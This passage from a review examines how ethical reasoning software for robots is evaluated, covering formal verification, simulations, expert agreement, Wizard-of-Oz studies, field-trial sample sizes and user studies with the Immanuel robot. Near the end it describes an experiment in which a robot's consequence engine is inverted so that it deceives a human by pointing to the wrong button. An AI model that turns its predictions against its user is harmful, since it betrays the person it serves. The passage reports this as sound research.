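Dennis and Fisher propose two kinds of property that developers can check without first solving every dilemma. The first is that the software applies its ethical theory correctly, which often means that it always picks the least unethical action available according to that theory. Software engineers call this check verification. The second is that the developers chose the right rules. They check this by specifying scenarios in which the right action is known, which software engineers call validation.

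Dennis and Fisher's governor based on Asimov's laws illustrates the first kind. They built an artificial environment that gave the governor two or three candidate tasks and every possible combination of comparisons between them. Under the first law, for example, one task might keep the person further from danger than another, less far, or equally far. Three tasks make three pairs, each with three possible results, so one law alone gives 27 combinations. A model checker searched through the combinations and confirmed that whenever the governor chose a task that broke the third law, every alternative broke the first or second. Dennis and Fisher note that this proves the governor follows its ranking but does not validate the ranking itself.

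For the second kind, they describe an uncrewed aircraft that must make an emergency landing. Its policy ranks harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. It has up to four places to land: a field with power lines, a field with people in it, an empty public road and an empty field. There are 15 combinations with at least one of these available. The team used model checking to confirm that the aircraft behaved as they wanted in each combination, including that it landed on the road only if the empty field was unavailable.

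In these scenarios the right answer is known. Everyone agrees that an aircraft shouldn't land on people when an empty field is available. Likewise, the developers of the smart home could state that it should always evacuate in a fire, by day or by night, without settling any question about double effect. Their model failed that check, which shows that such checks can catch errors. The approach covers only scenarios that somebody thinks of, but it tests the behaviour that follows from a set of values, which stakeholders are likely to miss when they read the model.

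A proof depends on the right specification, and it may also cover only part of the machine. Zhong and colleagues note that a program verified at the decision level may still have faults at the lower levels that control the machine. A governor that protects every human it detects will not protect someone its camera has classified as furniture.

According to Nallur, checking four properties of the uncrewed aircraft took four days, so its developers could not repeat the check in flight if the situation or the policy changed. As future work, Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system that learns its users' values could recheck itself against standard scenarios and report preferences that seem to conflict with ordinary ethics.

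More recent research extends what people can specify. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes a logic by Priya and Rao that combines obligation and permission with time, and can express properties such as fairness and explainability. It also describes work by Ghosh and Smith on changing environments and several interacting agents, again with an uncrewed aircraft as the example. Better logics let developers prove more about a model, but developers still need to check whether the model resembles the world.

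### Simulated worlds

In a simulation, the reasoner controls an agent in an artificial world, and researchers can run thousands of encounters, including ones too dangerous to stage. Simulations can reveal failures that no single verdict would show, such as a robot that keeps interrupting its task to deal with minor risks. But the simulated people behave only as the programmers expected real people to behave.

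Experiments with laboratory robots fall between simulations and tests with people. In one early experiment that Zhong and colleagues describe, Winfield and colleagues had a small wheeled robot try to keep another robot, which stood in for a human, away from a virtual hole. They also tested the robot with no proxy human, and with two in danger at once to create a dilemma. Real wheels and sensors introduce delays and errors that a simulation may leave out. However, the proxy human doesn't react as a person might, for example by getting annoyed, changing its mind or asking the robot to go away.

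Researchers who test a reasoner in simulation must also choose what to compare it with. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviews agents that learn ethical behaviour from rewards and penalties. The review covers either 62 or 48 papers, selected from 605 search results (the article gives both totals). Most of the papers did not state their ethical specification explicitly, so many of the agents are not ethical reasoners in the sense used here, but the researchers faced the same problem of evaluation. Very few teams shared a test setting, so they generally compared their agents with a baseline that had no ethics.

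That baseline is easy to beat. In two of the papers, an agent learns to play vegan Pac-Man, in which eating the ghosts counts as unethical. An agent penalised for eating ghosts will presumably eat fewer than one rewarded for it, but a line of code that forbids eating them would do at least as well. To show that ethical reasoning adds something, a study also needs to compare the agent with that simple rule. Vishwanath and colleagues also doubted that some of the examples were about ethics, including a robot chef that learns to cook the meals its owner likes.

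*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) reports a better-controlled comparison, although it also concerns systems outside this report's definition. It used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventure games, to compare the same kind of agent with and without a "moral model". For agents built on a language model, the moral model was a prompt with ethical instructions. The prompted agent was marginally worse on deception and better on the other moral measures. Only the prompt changed, so it is reasonable to attribute the difference to it. The paper also concludes that agents with such models are highly probable to make decisions aligned with moral values, but results from a set of games are not enough to show this.

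Research on agentic AI for social good, meaning systems that plan and act in areas such as disaster response and mental health, also makes claims that go beyond its tests. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026) argues that a benchmark result supports a claim about task performance but should not be treated as evidence of benefit to a community. A mental-health agent may score well in a controlled evaluation but behave differently with vulnerable users over several months. The same rule suits ethical reasoners. If a care robot respects every simulated refusal, that shows it can recognise simulated refusals, but not that it benefits the people it cares for.

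### Human judges

An expert-agreement test counts how often a system's verdicts match those of ethicists or other specialists. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes a version called the ethical Turing test. The machine and an ethicist respond to the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicist's. This is a better test than a worked example because someone outside the program supplies the answers and the machine can fail.

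A program can score well on agreement with an ethicist without doing any reasoning. Suppose a test has 100 cases in which a patient refuses treatment, and the ethicist would respect the refusal in 80 of them. A program that always respects refusals would score 80%. A fair report would include that score alongside the reasoner's, as well as how often a second ethicist agrees with the first. If two ethicists agree on 85% of cases, a reasoner that agrees with one of them on 95% has probably learned that person's habits.

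It also matters who prepares the cases. If the ethicist reads a paragraph about a patient while the program receives numbers for how far each action serves each duty, whoever chose the numbers has already made much of the moral judgment. Agreement then shows that the principle combines those numbers as the ethicist would, but not that the program could assess a patient and produce them itself.

Other evaluations ask lay people to read about or watch an action and rate whether it was right or acceptable. This is the natural way to test whether people accept a robot's decisions, and it is cheap enough to repeat in several countries. A high rating shows that those participants accept the action, not that the action is right. The ratings also assess the decision rather than the reasoning behind it. Participants who approve of a robot that refuses to lie would presumably approve just as much if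 its programmer had simply given it the rule "never lie".

Evaluators of language models have also found explanations hard to judge. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers assess AI moral reasoning, reports that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed such assessments and found that only some examined the models' justifications. Those that did typically checked for consistency or invented facts, or asked for subjective ratings. They did not test whether the reasoning supported the final decision. This is less of a problem with HERA because its explanations come directly from its calculation, so evaluators can go on to ask whether listeners understand them.

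*EEFA* (2026) criticizes ethics benchmarks for having language models label scenarios rather than act within them. Many of the expert-agreement tests and lay ratings used for older reasoners have the same limitation. Such tests can miss failures in practice, just as a nurse could do very well on an ethics exam and still not notice that her patient is frightened.

### When a hidden person runs the robot

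In a Wizard-of-Oz study, participants interact with a robot they believe is autonomous, while a hidden person chooses what it says or does. Researchers can use this method to show every participant the same behaviour, and to learn how people would react to a robot that refuses an order before doing the years of work needed to build one.

A study in which an operator or a script controls the robot provides evidence about the robot's behaviour, not about reasoning software. Suppose patients trust a robot more after it politely declines to lie, and an operator pressed the button that made it decline. The result supports building robots that decline to lie, but it can't show that HERA, or any other reasoner, would recognise the situation, reach that verdict in time and say it politely.

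Intermediate designs, in which only some parts run automatically, need the most care. A robot may run a real ethical reasoner but rely on researchers to describe the situation and write its spoken sentence in advance. Only the verdict then comes from the software. This design is probably hard to avoid, since about three quarters of the systems in the 2020 survey needed their input prepared by hand, but researchers should report which parts ran automatically. Tolmeijer and colleagues have no category for Wizard-of-Oz studies, so their label "tested with non-experts" doesn't show whether those people were given a working reasoner, a system operated by a person or a questionnaire.

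### Field trials and the number of encounters they need

Testing the developers' larger claims, that robots behave better or that patients fare better, requires a field trial that compares robots working with the reasoner switched on to robots working without it. Allocation should be random, and the people who judge the robots' actions should not know which version they are watching.

A robot with no safeguards is the easiest baseline to beat, and comparing a reasoner with it would show only whether the reasoner has any effect. Carefully written fixed rules and ordinary care are harder to beat. A trial could include all three baselines, but it would be expensive.

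The researchers must also define an ethically faulty action before they start. The lack of an agreed right answer is a smaller problem here, because they can count only faults that nearly everyone recognises, such as telling a visitor about a patient's diagnosis without permission. They would have to report hard dilemmas separately.

Even then the numbers are demanding. As an illustration with invented rates, suppose that robots without a reasoner act wrongly in 10% of encounters and that a reasoner would halve this to 5%. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (80% power), and they will accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference in either direction when there is none (a two-sided 5% test). The standard approximation for the number of encounters in each group is

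n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95] / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The term in square brackets measures the random variation in the two groups, and the denominator is the square of the difference the researchers hope to detect. So the trial needs about 430 encounters with the reasoner and 430 without it. The expected number of faults would be roughly 22 with the reasoner and 43 without it. With 40 encounters in each group, the expected numbers would be two and four, and chance could easily produce or reverse that difference.

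The formula also assumes that encounters are independent, which they usually aren't. If the robot misunderstands a patient on Monday, it will probably misunderstand the same patient on Tuesday. If each patient has ten encounters and the correlation between encounters with the same patient is 0.1, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 820 encounters, or 82 patients, in each group. Rarer faults require even larger samples. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% would take about 4,700 independent encounters in each group.

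Robots hopefully commit serious wrongs at a rate closer to 1% than 10%, so developers have good reason to begin with proofs and simulations, which let them examine rare situations deliberately. For the same reason, a small trial in which nothing went wrong is weak evidence that a robot is safe.

### Has evaluation improved since 2020?

The surveys don't show that evaluation has become more common. Zhong and colleagues (Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, 2025) found that nearly 50% of the top-down papers they examined had no evaluation. They did not count a discussion of example scenarios as an evaluation, so the comparable group in the 2020 survey includes systems evaluated informally as well as those not evaluated at all. A count from that survey's table puts 15 of its 30 top-down systems, or 50%, in this group.

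The match between the two surveys is not reliable evidence about recent practice. Many of the same older papers appear in both, and Zhong and colleagues aimed for a representative overview, not an exhaustive one. Their figure would therefore change slowly even if every recent paper included an excellent trial. Measuring recent practice would require a count restricted to systems published after 2020.

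Nallur's comparison of ten implementations shows how much such counts depend on the categories. Three of the ten have user studies and five have simulations, including two that have both. Four have neither. The comparison has no column for proofs, so those four include the uncrewed aircraft, even though its developers had used four days of computing time to verify it. Nallur also credits the 2017 paper on HERA, one of the field's best-known systems, with both a user study and a simulation, while Tolmeijer and colleagues, in a survey published the same year as Nallur's, list that paper under no evaluation.

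Researchers now have more tools for evaluating ethical reasoners. Zhong and colleagues list an open collection of dilemmas, a framework that generates test cases for ethical decisions, and Ethical Smart Grid, a simulator in which agents share energy and researchers can compare how fairly they do it. Many of these resources are not yet widely used. The field still has no standard measure, and the benchmarks researchers have begun to share mostly suit systems that learn from data. Explicit reasoners have had less support, which may help explain why their developers so often stop at a worked example.

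Newer proposals don't yet supply the missing field evidence. *EEFA* sets out a plan for auditing benchmarks and testing how agents behave during ordinary tasks, but reports no empirical results. Field evidence is also scarce outside machine ethics. *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, a review of agentic AI for social good, counted 36 conceptual studies and 30 simulations, but only 11 user studies and 5 field studies.

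## Does an ethical reasoner change how people judge and respond to a robot?

HERA's developers expected a robot with several ethical principles to be acceptable to more people, and thought it would be useful for the robot to express uncertainty when its principles conflict. Testing these claims requires user studies, and researchers in Freiburg have run several with Immanuel, a 3D-printed head that can nod, shake, move its eyes and open its jaw in time with a synthetic voice. In laboratory studies, the researchers put Immanuel in an armchair facing the participant, who sits on a sofa.

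### An argument about lying

In *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot*, Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen (2017) had people argue with Immanuel about whether a robot may lie to Mr Smith for the sake of his health. In every conversation, Immanuel first signalled that it was unsure whether the lie was right, then disagreed with the participant's view, whatever it was, and finally asked for a justification.

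People who leaned towards utilitarian judgments started out more certain than those who leaned towards deontological ones, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the dialogue. Because all the participants had the same kind of conversation, the study can't separate Immanuel's influence from the effect of having to defend a view, which a friend who disagreed or a written request for reasons might also have produced.

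The participants' arguments are more informative. Utilitarian participants disagreed about whether the lie was justified, and so did deontological ones. Their general leanings did not settle what they thought about Mr Smith, so giving a robot the ethical principle its user favours may not lead it to judgments the user shares. *Discussions about lying with an ethical reasoning robot* concludes that social robots need finer-grained ways to represent moral reasons. This is a fair criticism of HERA, which reduces a person's argument about trust to a few causal links and a whole number.

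### Thirty students and four robots

Wächter and Lindner (2018), in *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*, turned from opinions about lying to blame. They chose blame partly because people who blame someone can usually explain why. Immanuel told each of 30 students four stories about its "colleagues", robots of the same model but with arms and legs. One colleague had to decide whether to lie to Mr Smith. The other three faced these choices:

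- **Childcare.** A ten-year-old wants to watch a film rated unsuitable for children under twelve. All the other children have seen it, but the parent has forbidden it.
- **Shopping.** A robot shops for an elderly woman and always puts her change in a donation box for an orphanage. The cashier hands it €10 too much and will have to make up the loss personally. The robot can return the €10 or donate it.
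- **Coal mine.** Four miners are trapped in a runaway train. The robot can switch the train to a side track, where it will kill one miner who is working there.

Immanuel paused before the end of each story to ask what its colleague should do. It then said what the colleague had done and asked whether this was morally wrong, and why. The student rated how much blame the colleague deserved on an 11-point scale from 0 to 100. Each student heard randomly assigned endings, always with two robots taking the first option in the table below and two taking the alternative.

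| Dilemma | First option | Median blame for it | Median blame for the alternative | Students who preferred the first option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | Lie | 35 | 10 | 16 of 30 |
| Childcare | Allow the film | 80 | 0 | 2 of 30 |
| Shopping | Donate the extra €10 | 70 | 0 | 3 of 30 |
| Coal mine | Switch the train | 30 | 50 | 24 of 30 |

Across all four stories, median blame was 70 for the first option and 0 for the alternative. But the difference is clear only for the film and the cashier's money. For the lie, p = .042, which is not significant after correcting for testing four dilemmas. In the coal mine, the alternative had the higher median blame, but that difference could easily be chance (p = .44).

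Wächter and Lindner treat the first option in every story as the utilitarian one. They added up the medians to estimate how much blame a consistently utilitarian robot would receive, and got 35 + 80 + 70 + 30 = 215. A deontological robot that never lies, respects parents, is honest and causes no harm would receive 10 + 0 + 0 + 50 = 60. A third robot would follow Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, a psychological theory in which people weigh values such as benevolence, tradition and conformity against each other. Its total would be 40 if it chose the less blamed option in its undecided cases. They concluded that companion robots may do best with rules or values instead of utilitarian calculation.

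The value-based robot was bound to do well because Wächter and Lindner inferred its ranking of values from the same blame ratings they used to score it. A total of 40 is the lowest any robot could get from these four stories.

The utilitarian robot's bad result depends heavily on what counts as utilitarian. It gets 150 of its 215 points from allowing the film and donating the cashier's money. Wächter and Lindner assume that it would allow the film because this yields more happiness in the situation, though no student mentioned the child's happiness as a reason. A utilitarian robot that also counted the damage to the parent's trust might well refuse. In the shopping story, they admit that a utilitarian could be indifferent, since the sum of money is the same wherever it ends up, but they chose the interpretation that favours helping more people. If the robot returned the €10 instead, its total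 would fall to 145, and if it also refused the film, to 65, nearly the same as the deontological robot's 60.

The students' answers are therefore decent evidence that people dislike a robot that overrules a parent or keeps money that isn't its own. They are much weaker evidence about utilitarian reasoners, because the person who writes the model decides whether a broken agreement counts as a bad consequence.

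The students' reasons also show how much a two-option model leaves out. In the lying story, students mentioned the usefulness of the lie nine times, Mr Smith's responsibility for his own health seven times, and the betrayal of his trust five times. Five times, they advised the robot to look for another way to motivate him, which is not an option in HERA's model of the case.

### Does it help a robot to sound unsure?

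In a 2018 online pilot, Stellmach and Lindner tested part of HERA's proposal that a robot should signal its moral uncertainty (*Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot*). They showed 80 German speakers, recruited through social media, a video of the robot Immanuel explaining the footbridge version of the trolley problem. In this version, a man on a footbridge could save five people by pushing the big man next to him to his death on the track.

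In one version of the video, Immanuel says it would push the man to save the five. In the other, it makes the same decision but adds "hm", "I think" and "probably". It also speaks more slowly, pauses longer, looks at the viewer less and makes many unnecessary sideways head movements. Participants were randomly assigned, 45 to the confident robot and 35 to the hesitant one.

Stellmach and Lindner expected hesitation to make the robot seem more human and therefore make a better impression. They also expected people to blame a hesitating robot more, because an earlier experiment had found that people blamed humanlike robots more for sacrificing one person to save several.

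Hesitation did not noticeably improve people's impression of the robot. On five-point scales, the confident and hesitant robots scored 2.81 and 2.80 for competence, 1.65 and 1.64 for warmth, and 2.87 and 2.86 for morality. The hesitant robot caused slightly less discomfort (2.64 against 2.80), but the difference was not significant. The competence scale included words such as "reliable" and "capable", and the morality scale included "honest" and "principled", so the questionnaire roughly separated Malle's two kinds of trust. Hesitation had no visible effect on either kind. However, with groups of this size, the margin of error on the difference in morality is about 0.4 points either way, so the pilot could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

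The median blame rating was 4 out of 5 in both groups, and the difference between the groups narrowly missed significance (p = .052). Stellmach and Lindner then excluded the 27 participants who had heard of the trolley problem, reasoning that these participants might have made up their minds without listening carefully to the robot. Among the remaining 53, the median blame rating was 5 for the hesitant robot and 3.5 for the confident one (p = .029).

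This result is suggestive at best. The researchers split the sample after their main test failed, and both tests were one-tailed, so they checked only for more blame, not less. Two-tailed tests would give p-values of about .10 for the full sample and .06 for the newcomers.

Hesitation seems to have had less effect on how people judged the act itself. Of those who saw the confident robot, 73% judged the push morally wrong, compared with 77% of those who saw the hesitant one. A further test indicated, but only just, that the true difference is smaller than 20 percentage points. The researchers had no earlier studies to guide their choice of that margin.

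Stellmach and Lindner (2019), in a journal article also called *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot*, reported two experiments with similar videos. Again, people unfamiliar with the dilemma blamed the uncertain robot significantly more. The second experiment suggests that this was because participants perceived the uncertain robot as more humanlike, which statistically accounted for the higher blame. The first experiment closely resembles the pilot and may be the same one, so the pilot and these two experiments may not be three independent results.

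These findings count against the idea that people think better of a robot that admits its doubts. They are weaker evidence about the full proposal, in which the robot uses its doubt to hold back or consult someone, because Immanuel hesitated and then said that it would probably push the man anyway. Since 66 of the 80 participants would not have pushed him, most of them heard the robot hesitate and then favour an action they would not have taken themselves. Stellmach and Lindner also point out that a robot that pauses may seem to have thought the matter through, and that people tend to blame deliberate wrongs more than impulsive ones. They recommend adding a robot that decides to do nothing, and trying a less one-sided dilemma such as the lie to Mr Smith.

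Extra blame might even be a good sign, because a user alarmed by a robot's "I think, probably" may take over a decision the robot is unsure about. But the experiments measured people's opinions of the robot. To test for this benefit, a study would have to measure whether people step in when they should and leave the robot alone otherwise.

### Does agreement among principles predict acceptance?

The laboratory study and the pilot also allow a rough check of HERA's other claim, that more people will accept an action if several principles permit it. Neither paper makes this check, but the principles' verdicts follow from HERA's definitions.

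| Action | Utilitarian | Pareto | Double effect | People who would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the train in the coal mine | permits | permits | permits | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Lie to Mr Smith | permits | permits | forbids | 16 of 30 (53%) |
| Push the man off the footbridge | permits | permits | forbids | 14 of 80 (18%) |

(The last verdict under double effect assumes that the modeller treats the man's death as the means of stopping the trolley.)

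The first two rows fit the claim, but the third doesn't. Lying and pushing get the same verdict under each of the three principles, yet people were three times as likely to choose the lie. The students answered in person before they heard what the robot had done, while the online participants had already heard Immanuel's opinion, but I would not expect these differences to explain such a large gap.

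A better explanation is that HERA's means condition treats a false belief the same way as a killing. People evidently care about the difference, so counting principles is a poor way to predict what they will accept.

### Where the verdicts came from

HERA did not produce the verdicts that participants judged in the laboratory study or the pilot. Wächter and Lindner state that they don't use Immanuel's autonomous mode in their experiments. The students' conversations followed a Wizard-of-Oz design, in which an experimenter sat out of sight behind the student and started pre-recorded phrases and movements. Software synchronised the jaw with the speech. The experimenter also told students to speak clearly so that the robot could understand them, which encouraged them to think the robot was running the conversation.

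Whether a colleague had lied to Mr Smith was set at random. This is the right way to compare the blame for two decisions, but it means that even a working HERA reasoner could not have supplied the verdicts.

The pilot used recorded video and fixed sentences, and the researchers adjusted the hesitations by hand until they thought the result looked and sounded natural. The 2019 uncertainty experiments also used videos. In *Perception of Creative Responses to Moral Dilemmas by a Conversational Robot*, by Lindner, Kuhnert and colleagues, participants watched videos of four prepared responses to a dilemma.

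The 2017 conversations about lying are harder to classify. Immanuel could defend several ethical views, so HERA may have supplied some of its arguments. But the robot took whichever side the participant rejected, so its position came from the conversation plan and not from applying one principle to Mr Smith's case. Wächter and Lindner's remark about the autonomous mode also refers to their empirical experiments in general, so the earlier study may have worked in the same way.

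The scripted studies can't show how people react to a reasoner's own mistakes, because the scripts contained unpopular decisions but no absurd ones. For example, the smart home that refused to evacuate could have accurately explained its decision by telling residents that switching on the lights was a bad means to their safety. That explanation would probably destroy their trust, and justifiably so.

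### Explanations and advice

Krarup and colleagues came closer to testing the software in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022). In their system, a user suggests a change to a robot's plan, and the program generates an explanation that contrasts the plan with the suggestion. In a user study, the explanations helped people understand the ethical principles behind the robot's plans.

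This is the right kind of evidence for the claim that a reasoner can explain itself, but it doesn't show that people trust the robot. People who understand that a robot would lie to them may reasonably trust it less.

*Robots as Moral Advisors* (Kim and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a robot's moral advice changes what people do. Participants could earn extra money by cheating. Before they chose, a robot encouraged them to be honest, using advice based on deontology, virtue ethics (which emphasises good character) or Confucian role ethics (which emphasises the duties that come with a person's relationships). Overall, the advice did not discourage cheating, although there was preliminary evidence that the deontological version worked better than the others.

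A robot may discourage cheating without making any moral argument. In the first study in Petisca's doctoral thesis, a robot that only looked at people inhibited cheating, while one that made small talk did not. Anyone who claims that an ethical reasoner makes people more honest should therefore compare it with a much cheaper robot that only looks at them.

In Petisca's second study, people did the task at home, and they cheated as much with a video of a robot looking at them as they did alone. This suggests that a recorded robot may not affect people as a physically present one does, although homes and laboratories differ in other ways too. It is another reason to be careful with the uncertainty experiments, whose participants saw Immanuel only on a screen.

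Advice had more effect in a dissertation by Wolff, where people made choices in dilemmas that were described to them. The first study used nine dilemmas about sacrificing someone to save others, and the advice came with an explanation instead of a bare instruction. Deontological advice reliably led to more deontological choices, but utilitarian advice had little effect. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no meaningful difference. A second study, with 20 everyday dilemmas, also found that AI advice was as persuasive as human advice.

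In that second study, both altruistic and egoistic advice shifted people's decisions. A moral adviser therefore can't be judged by its influence alone, since a machine that recommended selfishness could also be influential. A reasoner can improve people's decisions only through the quality of its advice, which a test would have to assess separately. The test would also need to compare the reasoner's advice with fixed advice, which may be just as persuasive.

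### The robot's appearance

People's reactions also depend on features of the robot unrelated to its reasoning. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues ran three online experiments with the coal mine story that Wächter and Lindner later adapted. The agent at the switch was a repairman, a robot or an AI without a body, and either intervened or did nothing. The text about the robot was always the same, but some participants saw a drawing of a mechanical robot and others saw a humanoid one.

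The first experiment had 633 participants. They gave the repairman an average blame rating of 47.9 for diverting the train and 27.8 for letting it continue. The mechanical robot showed the reverse, with 24.0 for diverting the train and 31.4 for doing nothing. People seemed to expect a machine to sacrifice one life for four, while they would hold the same act against a person. The humanoid robot's pattern was closer to the repairman's, with 10.3 points more blame for acting than for doing nothing.

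The researchers take this as the first demonstration that a robot's appearance affects moral judgments about it, but the evidence is rather fragile. In the first experiment, the direct comparison between the two robots was not significant (p = .11), and the contrast between the mechanical robot and the human vanished when the story emphasised the miner who would die. The second experiment, the largest with 941 participants, failed to replicate the result because people blamed all the agents more for acting. In the third, with 423 participants, the contrast between the illustrated mechanical robot and the human returned, but only at p = .08. The artificial intelligence without a body drew roughly the same pattern of blame as the human, which a simple theory of humanlike appearance would not predict. Malle and colleagues acknowledge these problems and rest their case on the pattern across the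 three experiments.

Two less prominent results are arguably more useful to developers. In the first two experiments, about a third of participants refused to treat artificial agents as proper targets of blame, often by setting the scale to zero. A low average blame rating may therefore mean that people think a robot acted well, or that they think blaming a robot is silly. The other result comes from the first experiment, in which participants blamed the human more for intervening than for standing back, but also found him more intelligent and trustworthy when he intervened. If people react to robots in the same way, a developer who follows Wächter and Lindner in picking the design with the lowest total blame could end up with a robot that people trust less.

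Later studies disagree about how much the type of agent matters. Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception* describes University of Helsinki research in which participants read about trolley-like decisions by a human, a traditional-looking robot or one of two humanoid robots. They judged the humanoids' decisions less ethical than the same decisions by the human or the traditional-looking robot. In Malle and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people had treated the humanoid much like a human.

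In another set of experiments, summarised in PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents*, participants blamed an agent more for pushing someone off the footbridge than for doing nothing, whether the agent was a human or an AI. When the researchers compared the footbridge with the ordinary trolley problem, they also found the same average ratings of morality and wrongness for humans and AIs. This may be because people find some acts so objectionable that they hardly care who commits them.

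If appearance matters, people could accept a verdict from one robot but not from another, even if both use the same reasoner. Wächter and Lindner acknowledge that their results may not apply to humanoid robots other than Immanuel.

Researchers have also begun to study dilemmas with substantial but not lethal consequences. Armbruster, Mandl and colleagues (2024) include such low-stakes dilemmas in two online studies comparing responses to human and artificial agents. This is sensible because Wächter and Lindner's students had the clearest views about the film and the cashier's money, and a household robot is more likely to face decisions like those than a runaway train.

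*When I Choose for You* (Wiedemann, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2025) studies decisions that people make on another's behalf. Twenty participants sat next to a research assistant and read 42 dilemmas. After each one, the assistant's question, "What should I do?", appeared on the screen, and they picked a rule-based or a utilitarian answer for him. The researchers have only this human baseline so far. They plan to replace the assistant with a robot and expect people to choose more utilitarian answers for it.

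Participants were more likely to choose the rule-based answer when the dilemma involved personal relationships than when it set truth against compassion (p = .037). The estimated odds were about 16 times as high, but this estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from just above 1 to more than 200.

More importantly, the variance between individual dilemmas in Wiedemann and colleagues' statistical model was nearly seven times the variance between people. If this holds for judgments of robots too, recruiting more participants won't make up for using only a few dilemmas. Wächter and Lindner's ranking of ethical theories is based on four, and a different theory might have ranked first with another four.

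## Do robots behave better with an ethical reasoner in control?

Immanuel talked about moral choices but did not carry them out. In a smaller group of robots, the ethical reasoner determines whether the robot changes course, hands over a snack or calls a nurse. To show that these robots behave better with the reasoner, researchers need to compare what they do with what they would have done without it.

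### Rescuing a robot from a hole

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an ethical robot*, fitted a consequence engine to a small wheeled robot called A. In their example of how it chooses, a person is walking towards a hole and A has four possible moves. The engine simulates each move and scores the danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| A's move | Danger to A | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
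| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever A does, A makes the move that is safest for itself. Otherwise, it makes the move that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves right and risks a slow collision, because bumping into her may stop her before she reaches the hole.

In the experiments, H, the robot that stood in for the person, could not detect the virtual hole. Twice a second, A's engine tested about 30 possible moves, looking ten seconds ahead. Alone in the arena, A always avoided the hole. When H drove towards the hole, A always intercepted H, whose collision avoidance then made it turn away. Winfield and colleagues report no runs in which H approached the hole with A's engine switched off. But H was heading straight for the hole, so it is reasonable to credit the engine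 with the rescues.

The engine did much worse when two robots needed rescuing at once. A rescued at least one of them in about 58% of 33 runs and both in 9%. It rescued neither in about 14 runs. The two robots started at equal distances from the hole, so the engine favoured neither rescue, and A wavered between them until it was too late. *On internal models part 2* (Winfield, 2014) describes one such run as "really great dithering". In the successful runs, small differences in the robots' starting positions and times happened to break the tie.

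When only one robot was in danger, A always rescued it, so with two in danger it would probably have done better by picking one at random and sticking to that choice. Winfield and colleagues considered adding a rule for choosing between the two, but left it out because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis and not an engineering one. That is a fair reason, but leaving the rule out meant that A saved neither robot in about two runs out of five.

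The experiment supports a modest claim. According to a remark quoted in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, such a robot can take account of one kind of moral consideration, consequences. Choosing the right action all things considered requires much more.

### Asimov's laws and their opposite

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the idea to two NAO robots, which are small humanoids. One stood in for a human. The other had an "ethical layer" that simulated its options about once a second and could override its destination. The arena contained two tables, one of which the researchers designated as dangerous. The layer scored safety by the predicted final distance *d*, in metres, from that table:

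safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

If the human's predicted safety score is 0.75 or lower, the layer ranks the option by that score alone. Above 0.75, it uses the robot's own safety and whether the robot is obeying an order, giving more weight to obedience. The human's score passes 0.75 at about 36 cm from one table, so in this arena Asimov's First Law means keeping the human at least that far from it.

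The robot behaved as intended in all four experiments. With no orders and no human in danger, it abandoned its preset trip to the dangerous table and went to the safe one. When the human ordered it to the dangerous table, it went there. When the human walked towards danger, the robot moved into the human's path, although this brought it closer to the danger than the human got. It did this even when the human had ordered it elsewhere, and then carried out the order.

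Vanderelst and Winfield plot five runs of the first experiment but report none with the ethical layer switched off. They compare the robot's behaviour under different orders and dangers, which shows that it prioritises the laws correctly. They also gave the robot a top speed of about 8 cm per second and the human only 3 so that the robot had more room to intercept, but real people would be harder to catch.

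Nearly the same software can do harm. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, had two NAO robots play a version of the shell game, in which the human must choose one of two buttons and only the robot knows which is right. The robot can do nothing, go to either button or point to either button. For each of these five options, it predicts how good the result will be for the human (*q*ₕ) and for itself (*q*ₑ). Its behaviour then depends on which quantity it maximises:

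- With *q*ₕ, it helps. If the human heads for the wrong button, it waves its arms and points to the right one.
- With *q*ₑ, it competes. It goes to the right button itself and ignores the human.
- With −*q*ₕ, it sabotages. It points the human away from the right button, and does nothing if she is already making a mistake.

The predictions are identical in all three cases, so an accurate consequence engine is no guarantee that a robot is on its user's side.

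Vanderelst and Winfield also conclude that building ethical robots makes unethical ones easier to build. The experiment gives less support to this claim, because it shows only that a finished ethical robot is easy to corrupt. The prediction software in the shell game extends straight lines and assumes that the human goes wherever the robot points, so a malicious programmer could write it from scratch. The warning will matter more if ethical robots come to need detailed models of people's weaknesses and emotions, as Vanderelst and Winfield expect. They consider making each robot check its rules with a secure server that would disable the robot if the check failed, but they doubt that this would stop determined designers or hackers, and call for legislation.

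### Robots for patients and their carers

Arkin's original governor restrained the robot it ran on. Arkin, Jaeeun Shim and Michael Pettinati later developed one that responds to people's behaviour.

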